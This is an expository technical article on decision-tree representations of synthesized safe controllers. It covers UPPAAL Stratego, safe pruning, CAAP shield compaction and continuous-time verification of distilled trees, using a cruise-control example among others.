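# Kim Guldstrand Larsen's work on decision-tree controllers: compactness, safety verification and explainability

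## Why a synthesized controller needs a compact form

A controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly selects its next action, such as whether to open a valve or how hard to brake. Engineers mostly write controllers by hand. In controller synthesis, they instead write a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings and state what must never happen, and a program computes a controller that meets this requirement. The computed controller comes with a proof that it meets the requirement, but it tends to be a table with millions of rows, which no engineer can read and which may not fit on a small chip. Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark have therefore looked for ways to rewrite such controllers as decision trees, which are nested yes-or-no tests that end in an action.

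Kim Guldstrand Larsen has been a professor of computer science at Aalborg since 1993 and, according to his speaker biography for CONFEST (2026), a computer science conference, is prime investigator of the verification tool UPPAAL. UPPAAL is a model checker, which explores every behaviour a model allows and checks whether any breaks a stated requirement. Nearly all of the work on decision trees is joint, and Larsen shares the credit with changing groups of co-authors.

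### A car that must keep its distance

The running example in this research is a cruise controller. Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* demonstrates the method with a car called Ego that follows a car called Front. Once a second, both cars pick an acceleration. Ego picks first, without knowing what Front will do, and Front may then make the worst choice for Ego. Both choices hold until the next second, and this fixed interval between decisions is the *control period*. The gap between the cars must stay above 5 metres. A requirement like this, that something bad never happens, is a *safety property*. When Ego drives at random, the cars come too close within 100 seconds in about 85% of simulated drives.

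A *strategy* (many papers write "controller" or "policy") specifies which actions the controller may take in each state of the system. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019), which Larsen co-wrote, defines it as a function σ, where σ(γ) is the set of actions allowed in state γ for the next period. A state consists of the controller's current mode (Ego's acceleration), the environment's current mode (Front's acceleration) and the continuous variables (the two velocities and the gap). A strategy is deterministic if σ(γ) always contains exactly one action, and *permissive* if it may contain several. For example, a permissive strategy might let Ego either brake or hold its speed in a given state. A strategy is safe if no run that follows it ever leaves the acceptable states, either at decision points or between them.

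A gap of more than 5 metres now does not guarantee that Ego can stay safe. Suppose the gap is 20 metres, Ego is closing at 10 metres per second, and both cars can brake equally hard. If Front brakes as hard as Ego does, the closing speed stays at 10 metres per second and the gap reaches zero in two seconds. A safe strategy has to keep Ego out of such states, so it must forbid some actions whose harm would appear only several periods later. Researchers call a permissive strategy of this kind a *shield* when they use it to restrict a learning program to the actions the strategy allows.

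A *decision tree* is another way to write down a strategy. The controller starts at the top with the current state, follows the yes or no branch at each test, and ends at a leaf that names an action or a set of actions. Larsen's lecture slides *Synthesis of Safe and Optimal Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) show part of a tree for the car. Near the top, it tests whether Ego's velocity is at most −10, then whether the distance is at most 200, then whether Ego's velocity is at most 18. Each test compares one variable with one constant. Such a test is called an *axis-aligned predicate* because, on a chart with one axis per variable, it cuts the space at a right angle to one of the axes. Every leaf therefore covers a box of states.

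### From a model to a safe and cheap strategy

UPPAAL Stratego is the branch of UPPAAL that computes the car's strategy. Larsen (2017) divided the task into two problems: finding how Ego can drive so that no crash ever occurs, whatever Front does, and finding which of those ways of driving takes Ego as far as possible. The tool simplifies the model, then solves the two problems in that order.

In the full model, Front picks its acceleration at random, and differential equations govern the velocities and the gap. For the safety question, Stratego sets aside both the randomness and the continuous motion. It treats Front as an opponent that may make any move with a positive probability in the full model. This loses nothing that matters for safety, which, as Ashok and colleagues note, depends on which moves are possible and not on how likely they are. The strategy must exclude even a crash with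 a probability of one in a million.

The continuous motion is harder to handle. The simplified model uses whole-number values for speed and distance and updates them once a second, adding the average of the old and new relative velocities to the gap. A plot from Aalborg University shows that these values match the continuous ones at every whole second, but the gap can shrink and widen again between updates. Ashok and colleagues account for this with a guaranteed form of Euler's method, which solves differential equations step by step. They apply it to sets of states so that the guarantee holds throughout the period.

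What remains is a two-player game, which UPPAAL TIGA, an older branch of the tool, solves. The idea is easiest to explain backwards. We start with all the states in which the gap is above 5 metres, and remove every state in which each of Ego's actions has some reply by Front that leads outside the set. Removing those states may leave others without a safe action, so we repeat the step until there are no more to remove. If the starting state is removed, no safe strategy exists. In every state that is left, Ego has at least one action that keeps it inside the set whatever Front does. The strategy allows all such actions and no others, which makes it the most permissive safe strategy.

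The game for the car has a safe solution, but it is not much use for driving, because Ego may satisfy it by staying parked or reversing away from Front.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score, addresses this. The score here is the gap added up over 100 seconds, so a low total means Ego has kept up with Front. The program simulates many drives in the original model, where Front behaves randomly and motion is continuous, and learns which of the allowed actions lead to a low total. Aalborg University reports that the mean gap falls from 138 to 24 metres. The difference in speed between the two cars, which ranged from −22 to 30 under the merely safe strategy, stays between −4 and 4.

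The learned strategy σ′ needs no safety proof of its own, because in every state it allows only actions that σ also allows. Every drive possible under σ′ is therefore also possible under σ, and no drive under σ ends in a crash. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* that a controller learned without such a restriction has no guarantee of safety, even when its designers shape the rewards to encourage it.

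A strategy's safety is proved for the model, but the program only estimates its cost from simulations. Larsen acknowledges in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games* (2019) that the tool's original learning method could get stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves even though a better one exists. He reports that newer methods, including one based on the standard technique of Q-learning, find significantly better strategies. The papers therefore tend to describe strategies as "safe" but only "near-optimal".

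### The table, and the case for trees

A strategy is a function on states, and the simplest way to store it is to list its value for each state. Stratego outputs such a list, with each row giving a state and what the controller may do there. The number of rows multiplies with each added variable. For example, if the gap could take 200 whole-number values and each velocity 30, there would be 200 × 30 × 30 = 180,000 combinations, and three possible accelerations for each car would raise that to 1.62 million. The actual list for the car has almost six million entries, whereas Ashok and colleagues needed a tree of only 2,713 nodes. Much of the list is repetitive. If Ego has to brake at a gap of 30 metres, it probably has to brake at 29 and 28 as well, but the list has a separate row for each.

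Larsen's 2022 slides give the size of the car's strategy as "4Mb", which is small for a laptop but more than many microcontrollers can hold. Controllers can be much larger than this. In 2019 Larsen wrote that even moderately sized systems can produce controllers whose descriptions run to gigabytes. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) still addresses the problem of size. It is about automatically computing compact shields for hybrid systems, which, like the car, mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

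The 2019 paper is the only one in which Larsen makes the case for trees without co-authors. It is a few pages long, and he wrote it for an invited talk at CONCUR, a conference on the theory of concurrent systems. It starts from the requirement that the strategies run as control programs on embedded platforms, the small computers built into devices. One way to avoid storing a strategy is to keep recomputing it while the system runs. Larsen reports that researchers have done this successfully for heating and traffic control. But it may be too slow where the answer is due within milliseconds, as in adaptive cruise control, one of his examples.

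Another way is to train a neural network to reproduce the table. Larsen grants that a network's small memory use is attractive, but warns that networks "may easily destroy the guarantee of safety". He gives no experiment to support this, but one is hardly necessary, because training reduces a network's average error over many states, and an error in a single state can break the guarantee. A network that reproduced 99.9% of six million rows would get 6,000 wrong, and one of those might be the state in which Ego had to brake.

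Decision trees built by ordinary machine-learning software can also lose the safety guarantee. Each leaf gives the majority answer among the examples that reach it, and that answer may cause a crash for the outvoted minority. In Larsen's paper, a leaf may offer an action only if the proven strategy allows it in every state the leaf covers. This makes the tree *safe by construction*, meaning that each step of producing it preserves the guarantee and no later check is needed. A program can then turn the tree into nested if-statements for the device to run. The safety advantage over neural networks therefore comes more from the rule for leaves than from the tree's shape.

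Larsen also calls the trees "more understandable" than the original strategies. His sentence appears word for word in the abstract of the paper by Ashok and colleagues. The 2019 paper adds no evidence that the trees are easier to understand, such as a test with engineers who had to read one.

Larsen's later statements put little weight on explainability. In Aalborg University's *DKK 30 mill project grant for providing a safety shield* (2021), a news item about a new six-year project, he says that machine learning "may lead to inexplicable situations". He is concerned about a car meeting something absent from its training data, and his remedy is a safety shield. The phrase "comprehensible techniques" in the article is the university's, not his. The funder's description of the same project, Villum Fonden's *S4OS* (2021), is about systems with guaranteed safety and security that can also be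 certified, and does not mention explainability. In the 2022 slides, Larsen defines a compact controller as one that may fit a given embedded platform, and the word "explainable" appears only in the title of a paper by other researchers. SCooL 2024's *Schedule for GandALF* (2024) lists his invited talk on shielded reinforcement learning under a title that names safety and optimality. None of these sources contains an argument by Larsen alone that learned controllers ought to be explainable.

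### Inherited safety and verified safety

A decision tree can be shown to be safe in two ways. In the 2019 paper, the tree inherits its safety from a permissive strategy already proved safe, because it never allows anything that the strategy forbids. One can also learn a tree without any guarantee and verify it afterwards, by computing which states the controlled system can reach and checking that none of them is unsafe. *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2024) takes this second approach, and Larsen is one of its four authors.

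The inheritance route requires a proven strategy, so someone must first solve the game, which grows with every variable in the model. The verification route can start from any decision tree, including one trained to imitate a neural network. But the tree may be unsafe, or the computation may be too coarse to determine whether it is safe.

Neither kind of proof makes a tree small or easy to understand. The table with six million rows is safe, but it is neither small nor readable. A tree with a single leaf that makes Ego accelerate in every state is as small as possible and easy to understand, but it is unsafe because Ego crashes. A tree of 2,713 nodes may fit on a chip with its safety guarantee intact, but an engineer who wants to know why Ego brakes in a particular state might still have to follow a dozen tests on speed and distance, none of which need match a reason a driver would give.

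## Trees that inherit safety from a proven strategy

Ashok and colleagues turn Stratego's table into a tree by using the table as training data for CART, a standard decision-tree learning algorithm. They had to modify CART because decision-tree software normally accepts some errors in return for a smaller tree.

### A tree without errors

The learner starts with all the states in one node. It tries every available test, such as "distance is at most 30", and keeps the one that best separates states with different allowed actions. It measures this by entropy, which for a set of states X is

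H(X) = −Σₐ [pₐ log₂ pₐ + (1 − pₐ) log₂(1 − pₐ)],

where pₐ is the share of states in X that allow action a. An action that every state allows, or that none allows, adds 0 to the sum. An action that half of them allow adds 1. The learner picks the test that gives the lowest total entropy in the two resulting groups, then treats each group in the same way.

Ashok and colleagues keep splitting until the entropy reaches zero, which means the strategy allows the same actions in every state of a leaf. Most decision-tree software stops earlier, because training data usually contain noise and a tree that reproduces every example would include it. Ashok and colleagues can split further because a strategy table has no noise and already contains every state in which the controller must choose an action.

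Each leaf stores two numbers per action: how many of its states disallow the action, and how many allow it. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a node with ten states and the counts (0, 10), (2, 8) and (9, 1). All ten states allow the first action, eight allow the second, and one allows the third. The entropy is about 1.2, so the learner would normally split this node again. If it stopped here instead, the usual majority rule would permit the first and second actions, although two of the ten states disallow the second. The stricter rule for safe trees permits only actions that every state in the leaf allows, which they call *pure*, so it would permit only the first. The controller could then no longer take the second action in the eight states where it is safe, but it would also never take it in the two where it is unsafe.

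Like Stratego's learned strategy, the tree τ is safe because it allows only actions that the proven strategy σ allows. For every state s in the table, τ(s) is a subset of σ(s).

However, a leaf covers a whole box of states, some of which are missing from the table. The table omits speeds and distances between whole numbers, and the safety argument for these relies on the guaranteed Euler method. It also omits states from which no strategy can guarantee safety. The tree still assigns an action to these states, which may be a bad one, but a car that starts in a safe state and follows the tree never enters them.

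### Tables, diagrams and trees

Ashok and colleagues tested the method on the cruise controller, a two-room heating model and a two-tank water model. The heating controller switches a heater on or off in each room while the outdoor temperature varies. The tank controller opens and closes two valves to keep the water levels within limits. The researchers also stored each strategy as a binary decision diagram, a format that verification tools often use for large tables.

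| Model | Table entries | Entries with a decision | Diagram nodes (median) | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5,931,154 | 304,752 | 4,728 | 2,713 |
| Two rooms | 1,924,708 | 509,715 | 20,214 | 487 |
| Two tanks | 23,182 | 23,182 | 69 | 1 |

Most of the 5.9 million entries for the car describe moments when the controller has nothing to decide. It is fairer to leave those out and compare the remaining 304,752 entries with the tree's 2,713 nodes, which gives a reduction by a factor of about 110 instead of 2,200.

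A binary decision diagram tests single bits. To recognise the number 6, which is 110 in binary, it needs three tests, whereas a tree can compare the entire number with a constant in one node. The diagram saves space by storing identical parts only once, but it has to test the bits in the same order on every path, and its size depends heavily on that order. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so programs rely on heuristics. Ashok and colleagues tried 40 random starting orders for each model and improved each with a standard heuristic. Even the smallest diagram for the car had 3,470 nodes, and the smallest for the two rooms had 16,370. Building one diagram also took roughly ten times as long as learning the tree.

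Node counts may slightly understate the tree's size relative to the diagram's, because each tree node has to store a constant as well as the name of a variable. That could matter for the car, where the best diagram is only 28% larger than the tree, but it can hardly matter for the two rooms.

In the two-tank case, the optimised strategy takes the same action in all 23,182 states, so the tree learner finds zero entropy at the root and stops with one node. The diagrams needed at least 65 nodes. A diagram must give an answer for every bit pattern, including patterns that correspond to no valid state and action, while a tree learner can ignore whatever is absent from its examples.

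*Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) had already argued for error-free trees. It compared them with diagrams on games whose variables are all true or false, the setting diagrams were designed for. For 394 safety strategies that control a system of washing tanks, the tree was smaller every time and averaged 24% of the diagram's size, even though each diagram used the best of 1,000 random variable orders. When dedicated reordering algorithms chose the order, the tree was still smaller in 386 cases. The tree was also smaller in 925 of 976 games generated from random logical formulas.

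Brázdil and colleagues also addressed a weakness of entropy. If an answer is yes exactly when two bits are equal, testing either bit alone leaves both groups evenly mixed, so ordinary learners stop or split at random. The algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues looks two tests ahead when no single test seems to help, but its trees give only one action per state. The trees of Ashok and colleagues can hold sets of actions, so they can be shrunk further without losing safety.

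### Trading actions for size

The learner can produce a smaller tree by stopping its splits early. It does not split any node with fewer than k states, where k is the *minimum split size*. At k = 2 the tree is complete. At k = 11, the node with ten states from the example would remain a leaf and offer only its first action.

The other way is *safe pruning*, which works on a finished tree. The program looks for a test with a leaf on either side and compares the pure actions of the two leaves. If one leaf allows {decelerate} and the other {decelerate, neutral}, it replaces the test and both leaves with a single leaf that allows {decelerate}. If the two leaves have no action in common, it does not change them. One pass over the tree is a round, and p is the number of rounds. Each round can create new pairs of leaves that the next round can merge.

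Both methods only remove actions, so τ(s) remains a subset of σ(s) and the tree remains safe. The only possible failure is a leaf with no actions. Safe pruning prevents this, and if k is too large, the program detects the empty leaf while building the tree.

Neither method can shrink a strategy much if it allows only one action per state, because a leaf covering two states with different actions would have no action allowed in both. Ashok and colleagues therefore shrink the permissive safe strategy first. Stratego then learns a low-cost strategy within the smaller tree, and they store the result as an exact tree. However, pruning may remove the action Stratego would have chosen. For example, if the safe strategy lets Ego brake or hold its speed, and pruning leaves only braking, Ego has to fall further behind Front than safety requires.

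For the car, the cost is again the total gap to Front. Some of the settings they tried are:

| k | p | Tree nodes | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,929 | 3,030 |
| 90 | 1 | 1,323 | 3,741 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,249 | 4,210 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,131 | 14,039 |
| 100 | 2 | 877 | 14,292 |

Performance falls slowly at first as the tree shrinks. A tree 29% smaller performs 15% worse, and one half the size performs about 42% worse. At p = 2, moving from k = 10 to k = 20 then removes 118 nodes but more than triples the total performance gap.

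Ashok and colleagues do not explain the jump. If the total covers 100 seconds, as in Aalborg University's version of the example, then 14,039 corresponds to an average gap of about 140 metres, almost the same as the 138 metres the safe strategy gave before any learning. The pruned tree may therefore have lost the actions Ego needs to keep up with Front. All six trees are equally safe, and their sizes do not show where the jump occurs, so an engineer would have to simulate each candidate to find it.

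The effect is milder in the two-room model, where the tree shrinks from 543 nodes to 77 while the cost rises by 57%, from 2,096 to 3,286. (The 543-node tree is probably for the safe strategy and the 487-node tree in the earlier table for the optimised one, since Ashok and colleagues list them that way in their 2019 slides.) The lowest cost, 1,989, came from a slightly reduced tree with k = 50 and no pruning. The authors suspect that Stratego learns faster when it has fewer actions to try. The difference is only 5%, so it could also be luck, because the learning relies on random simulations.

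### Merging the cells of a grid

*Uppaal Coshy* describes a tool that computes shields, together with an algorithm called CAAP that rewrites a finished shield as a smaller one. The smaller shield allows exactly the same actions in every state, and CAAP produces it without learning from examples.

The paper's main example is a bouncing ball that must never come to rest. Every 0.1 seconds a player decides whether to hit it, which works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Coshy divides the possible states into a grid of 1,430,000 cells (1,300 velocities × 550 heights × 2 conditions, in the air or stopped) and stores the allowed actions for each cell. A coarser grid would take less space, but the shield would forbid more actions than necessary, or every action in every cell. With CAAP, Coshy can compute the shield on the fine grid and merge cells afterwards.

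It picks a cell that it has not yet dealt with and tries to extend it by one step along one of the variables, chosen at random. The larger rectangle (or box, with more variables) has to satisfy three rules:

1. All the cells in it allow the same set of actions.
2. It does not overlap a rectangle that the program has already finished.
3. It does not cut up a region of the original partition in a way that leaves more than one rectangle over.

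Breaking rule 1 would change the shield, and breaking rule 2 would give some states two entries. Rule 3 keeps the number of regions from growing, because removing a rectangle from the corner of a large region leaves an L-shape that takes two rectangles to cover. A single step can never cut a cell on a uniform grid, so rule 3 matters only when the program starts from regions of uneven size.

If a step breaks rule 1 or 2, the program undoes it and stops extending the rectangle along that variable. If a step breaks rule 3, the program first tries to extend further, to the far edge of the region it has cut. Once the program can no longer extend the rectangle along any variable, it moves to another cell. This greedy procedure does not always find the smallest set of rectangles.

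For the bouncing ball, it reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds. Half of the original cells were easy to merge because the ball has stopped in them and the shield treats them all alike. It also reduced the cells for a voltage converter from 136,800 to 571 regions, for a random-walk game from 40,000 to 60, and for a small water-tank model from 168 to 24.

A device using a list of regions would have to search it for the one that contains the current state, which is slow, so the program builds a new tree over the regions. A test at the top of a tree divides the whole space in two, which nearly always splits some regions. The program looks for tests that split as few regions as possible while leaving about the same number on each side. The new tree divides the space more finely than the list did, but the authors found the increase negligible compared with the overall reduction.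 CAAP can also run again on the new tree, although most of the reduction comes from the first pass.

These figures count regions, whereas those for the cruise controller count nodes. A tree with 2,972 leaves has 5,943 nodes, so the ball's shield is larger than the car's tree, even though the ball has fewer variables. But the ball's tree is a full shield. CAAP removes no actions, so a program that learns under the compact shield can choose from the same actions as before, without losing performance. A better choice of coordinates can also make the grid itself smaller. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) reduced the ball's grid from 520,000 cells to 650 by replacing the ball's height with its mechanical energy.

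### How safe the original is

CAAP preserves Coshy's shield exactly, so the result is only as safe as the original shield, which Coshy has not proved safe.

Solving the safety game requires finding which cells the system can reach from each cell under each action. No algorithm can always do this for systems as general as those Coshy accepts, so Coshy estimates the reachable cells by simulation. It places evenly spaced points in each cell (three per variable for the ball, so nine in all), simulates the system from each point until the next decision, and records the cells in which the simulations end. It may miss a cell that the ball can reach from a point in between. The game then leaves out one of the opponent's moves, and the shield may allow an action that it should forbid. Coshy also draws chance events at random, so it may never draw the worst one.

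The evidence for these shields is therefore statistical. None of the 10,000 simulations run for each of the four models was unsafe. For the ball, this gives 99% confidence that at most 0.053% of runs are unsafe. (The paper states the shields are at least "99.47% safe", which seems to be a slip for 99.947%.) The ball's runs also followed a strategy already trained to play well. In their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with a player that acts at random, because a trained one may seldom test the shield.

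Coshy builds on the method of that 2023 paper, which warns that a sampled shield is "not necessarily safe". In one of its experiments, a shield built with two sample points per variable on a fairly coarse grid allowed an unsafe run. With four points on the same grid, none of a million runs was unsafe.

They also computed a shield for the ball with JuliaReach, a tool that overapproximates the set of states a system can reach, so it never misses a reachable state. This shield was safe by construction and only slightly more restrictive than the sampled one, but it took 41 hours to compute instead of 19 minutes. CAAP would work equally well on such a shield, and the resulting tree would be provably safe.

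The tree for the cruise controller has a stronger basis. UPPAAL TIGA solved the game exactly, and the guaranteed Euler method covers the time between decisions. The method replaces each continuous variable with a lower and an upper bound. From the bounds at the start of a control period, it computes bounds that contain the true value at every moment until the next decision. It then rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that TIGA can work with whole numbers. Front may make any move that is possible for some value between the bounds. Each of these steps can only make the strategy more cautious.

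Larsen, le Coent and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Control Synthesis for Continuous Systems in Uppaal Tiga*, introduced this combination and found the guaranteed strategy only slightly more conservative than an earlier one without the guarantee. The difference looks larger once Stratego has optimised both. In the experiments by Ashok and colleagues, the total gap was 1,855 for a car that is safe only when it makes a decision and 2,627 for one that is safe throughout, 42% more. The guarantee also more than tripled the number of table entries, from 1.8 to 5.9 million, but the tree shrank slightly, from 2,899 nodes to 2,713.

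The proof still depends on the model of the two cars. In the model, each car can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared or hold its speed, and it switches between these instantly. A real car can brake several times harder. If the car in front did so, neither the table nor the tree would guarantee that Ego could stop in time.

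## Verifying a learned tree in continuous time

A decision tree can inherit a safety guarantee only from a strategy that has already been proven safe. Schilling and colleagues note that it is generally unclear how to obtain such a strategy for systems with nonlinear equations of motion. They instead start from a neural network that has learned the task by reinforcement learning, train a small decision tree to imitate it (*distillation*), and then try to prove that the tree is safe.

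For three of their four systems they use Viper, a distillation algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Viper runs the system with the current tree, labels every state it enters with the action the network would have chosen there, adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree. The training data then covers states that the tree reaches through small mistakes, which would be missing from a recording of the network alone because the network never visited them. After many rounds Viper keeps the best tree. It also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, which keeps the trees small. For a perfect score at the video game Pong, Viper's tree needed 769 nodes, whereas the tree from an older method that weights all states equally needed 7,967.

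### The reach-avoid question

The controlled system consists of differential equations, a decision tree and a control period τ. The equations, ẋ = f(x, u), describe how the state x changes while the controller applies action u. The tree gives one action for each state, and the controller looks up the current state in it at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on. This system has no opponent like Front, so each starting state leads to exactly one course of motion. Verification is still difficult because there are infinitely many starting states.

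The *reach-avoid* question is whether the system, from every state in a starting set, reaches a goal set G by a deadline T without entering an error set E on the way. If we assume that the system stays in the goal once it gets there, the answer is yes exactly when

R(T) ⊆ G and R[0, T] ∩ E = ∅,

where R(T) contains the states the system can be in at the deadline, and R[0, T] those it can be in at any moment up to then.

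The second condition covers every moment because a violation can occur between two decisions, as with the gap between the two cars. One of the paper's systems is a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone that has to stay inside a corridor and whose controller makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. In an example with invented numbers, the drone is 1 centimetre inside the corridor's edge and drifting outwards at 1 metre per second when the controller starts accelerating it back at 10 metres per second squared. After 0.1 seconds it is 4 centimetres outside. After 0.2 seconds it is 1 centimetre inside again, so a check at only the two decision instants would miss the violation.

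Bastani and colleagues had checked safety only at the moments when the tree makes a decision. They wrote the tree and the physics as linear constraints linking each step's state to the next, then used Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to search for a sequence of states that violates the safety requirement. If none exists, the tree is safe for the number of steps checked. In a simplified version of Pong, this method found a starting position from which a tree that had played perfectly in tests would miss the ball.

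Their proof for *cart-pole*, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, is much weaker. It covers only ten steps, which is a fifth of a second at the control period Schilling and colleagues use, and it replaces the nonlinear equations with a linear approximation without bounding the error. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *VESPA* that a tree can pass a ten-step proof and still fail. They distilled 21 cart-pole trees with Viper, and for 20 of them they found starting states that lead to a failure within 200 steps. One tree that passed a ten-step proof had a nearly perfect average score and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

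### From one decision to the next

The algorithm by Schilling and colleagues follows a whole set of states at once. In each control period it does the following:

1. It pushes the set down the tree, which may cut it into pieces, and ends with one action for each piece.
2. For each piece, it computes a set that encloses all the motion during the period, and a second set that encloses the states at the end of the period.
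3. It adds the first set to its record of reachable states and goes back to step 1 with the second.

Step 2 uses *Taylor models*, each of which is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds its error. The paper's example is x² − x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, with an error between −0.5 and 0.5. The polynomial ranges from 0.75 to 3, so the model represents all numbers from 0.25 to 3.5. For a moving system, the model has the form P(x₀, t) + I, in the notation of *TERA* (2026), a newer tool. P is a polynomial in the starting state and the time, and the interval I is wide enough that the true state always lies within P + I. The program gets the states at the next decision by substituting the end of the period for t, and every state in between by substituting the whole period. Unlike a box, a polynomial can also record how variables depend on each other, for example that the states with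 the largest angle are also the fastest.

In step 1, the program draws a box around the set and compares the box with the test at each node. If the whole box lies on one side of the test's constant, the set follows the matching branch and the program ignores the other. If the box straddles the constant, the program cuts the box in two.

The paper's cart-pole tree has only two tests. θ is the angle of the pole in radians and ω is its angular velocity, and both are negative to the left. If θ ≤ −0.014, the controller pushes the cart left. Otherwise, it pushes left if ω ≤ −0.201 and right if not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program has reached a box in which θ runs from −0.02 to 0.01 and ω from −0.25 to −0.15. The first test splits the box in two, and the second splits the part with the larger angles, which gives three pieces. The last column follows approximately from the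 paper's equations.

| θ | ω | Push | ω after one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 to −0.014 | −0.25 to −0.15 | left | −0.09 to 0.01 |
| −0.014 to 0.01 | −0.25 to −0.201 | left | −0.09 to −0.04 |
| −0.014 to 0.01 | −0.201 to −0.15 | right | −0.37 to −0.31 |

Two nearly identical states on either side of ω = −0.201 are about 0.32 apart after one period, so the program has to follow the pieces separately. In the talk *Verification of AI-controlled systems* (2023), Schilling contrasts trees, which have only a few actions but jump between them, with neural networks, which can output infinitely many actions but usually give similar ones in similar states. The program does not cut a set if all the leaves it reaches hold the same action. If ω in the example had stayed below −0.201 throughout, the whole box would have gone left in one piece.

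### What the enclosure proves

Each step overapproximates, so the computed set contains all the reachable states and possibly others. If this set avoids the error set and ends inside the goal, the real system does too, and the proof covers every starting state and every moment. If the computed set touches the error set, the overlap may contain only states added by the overapproximation, so the method can prove that a tree is safe but cannot prove that it is unsafe.

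Most of the added states come from the cuts. Cutting a curved set exactly is hard, so the program cuts the box around it. If the states lie along a diagonal, for example, the box also includes two empty corners, which the program then treats as reachable. These corners spread with the rest of the set and may cross further tests, causing more cuts and more empty corners. Researchers call this accumulation the *wrapping effect*. One remedy is to divide the starting set into smaller sets, each of which is more likely to pass a test without being cut.

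*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) measures how abruptly an enclosure can lose precision when a system repeatedly crosses a switching surface. It compares Taylor models with another kind of polynomial enclosure on a benchmark. Through the fifth crossing, the widths of the two enclosures differed by at most a factor of 1.1. By the ninth, the Taylor enclosure was 3.6 times as wide as the other, and at the tenth it grew so large that the proof failed. This was a stress test, with a starting set 82 times as wide as the benchmark's usual one. The controller was a neural network, but a decision tree also has switching surfaces, one at every test that separates two actions.

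So far the proof holds only up to a deadline, but a *fixpoint* check can extend it to all future time. If all the states at the start of some control period lie inside the sets from the starts of earlier periods, the system can only repeat motions that the program has already enclosed. The program has to compare states at the starts of periods because in the middle of a period the controller is still holding an older action, so the same state may continue differently than it would after a fresh lookup. Checking whether one Taylor model lies inside others is difficult, so the program runs the check only just after a cut, when it has plain boxes to compare.

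### Why no method can always succeed

For nonlinear equations, the reach-avoid question is undecidable even without a controller, so no program can answer it correctly in every case. Schilling and colleagues prove that, without a deadline, a tree controller makes the question undecidable even when the dynamics are as simple as ẋ = u, where the action sets how fast each variable changes. With a control period of 1, a variable that changes at rate 1 grows by 1 between decisions.

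The proof turns such a system into a *two-counter machine*, a minimal computer with two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop. These machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and no program can determine for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

In the encoding, x₁ and x₂ hold the counters and a third variable, x_pc, holds the number of the current instruction. The upper part of the tree tests x_pc ≤ 1, x_pc ≤ 2 and so on to find the current instruction, and the part below carries it out. If instruction 5 adds 1 to the first counter, its leaf holds the action (1, 0, 1), which raises x₁ by 1 and x_pc from 5 to 6. If instruction 6 jumps to instruction 2 when the first counter is zero, the tree tests x₁ ≤ 0 and applies (0, 0, −4) if true and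 (0, 0, 1) otherwise. The stop instruction brings x_pc to 0, and the goal set contains all the states where x_pc is 0. The system therefore reaches its goal exactly when the machine stops, so a program that could decide every reach-avoid problem could also decide whether any given machine stops.

With a deadline, the question for these simple dynamics becomes *PSPACE-complete*. A program can answer it using memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, because it can follow one course of motion at a time and store only the current state and the number of periods so far. It may still need exponential time. "Complete" means the question is at least as hard as every other question answerable with that much memory, so computer scientists do not expect a fast general method. The hardness proof uses a similar encoding, with one variable for each cell of a computer's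 limited memory tape.

The algorithm computes the whole reachable set, which can take even longer. In the worst case, a tree with ℓ leaves cuts each set into ℓ pieces every period, which gives ℓᵏ sets after k periods. For the quadrotor's tree, with 89 leaves and 30 periods, that would be about 10⁵⁸ sets. In practice, most sets pass down a single branch.

### What the experiments proved

Schilling and colleagues verified five trees for four systems. The quadrotor's tree came from 500 recorded decisions of an existing neural network. For the other systems, they trained networks themselves, distilled them into trees with Viper and removed redundant nodes by hand. The running times in the paper's table, which are averages over ten runs, differ from those in its text.

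| System | Nodes | Actions | Time in the table | Time in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | 2 | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | 2 | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 2 | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | 3 | 7 s | 16 s |
| Quadrotor | 177 | 8 | 84 s | 6.5 min |

The paper does not explain the differences. Schilling repeated the table's figures in his talk. All runs took minutes at most on a laptop.

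For cart-pole, they proved that the pole never tilts more than 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) from starting angles of up to 0.05 radians. (The text says 0.06 degrees, which must be a slip, since the pole may start at a larger angle than that.) The computation covers half a second, or 25 decisions, and the fixpoint check extends the result to unlimited time. The program found the fixpoint only for θ and ω, which they consider sufficient because the tree never tests the cart's position or speed. This is enough to bound the pole's tilt, but the proof does not rule out the cart drifting ever further along the track, and a real track has limited length. In the version of the task that König and colleagues use, the controller fails if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

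The acrobot is a pair of linked rods that must swing its free end up to a given height. Both of its trees always succeed, but the proof covers only a single starting state and a box 0.001 radians wide in each angle. The mountain car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first roll back to gain speed. This system is defined in discrete steps, and the car always reaches the top within 132 of them.

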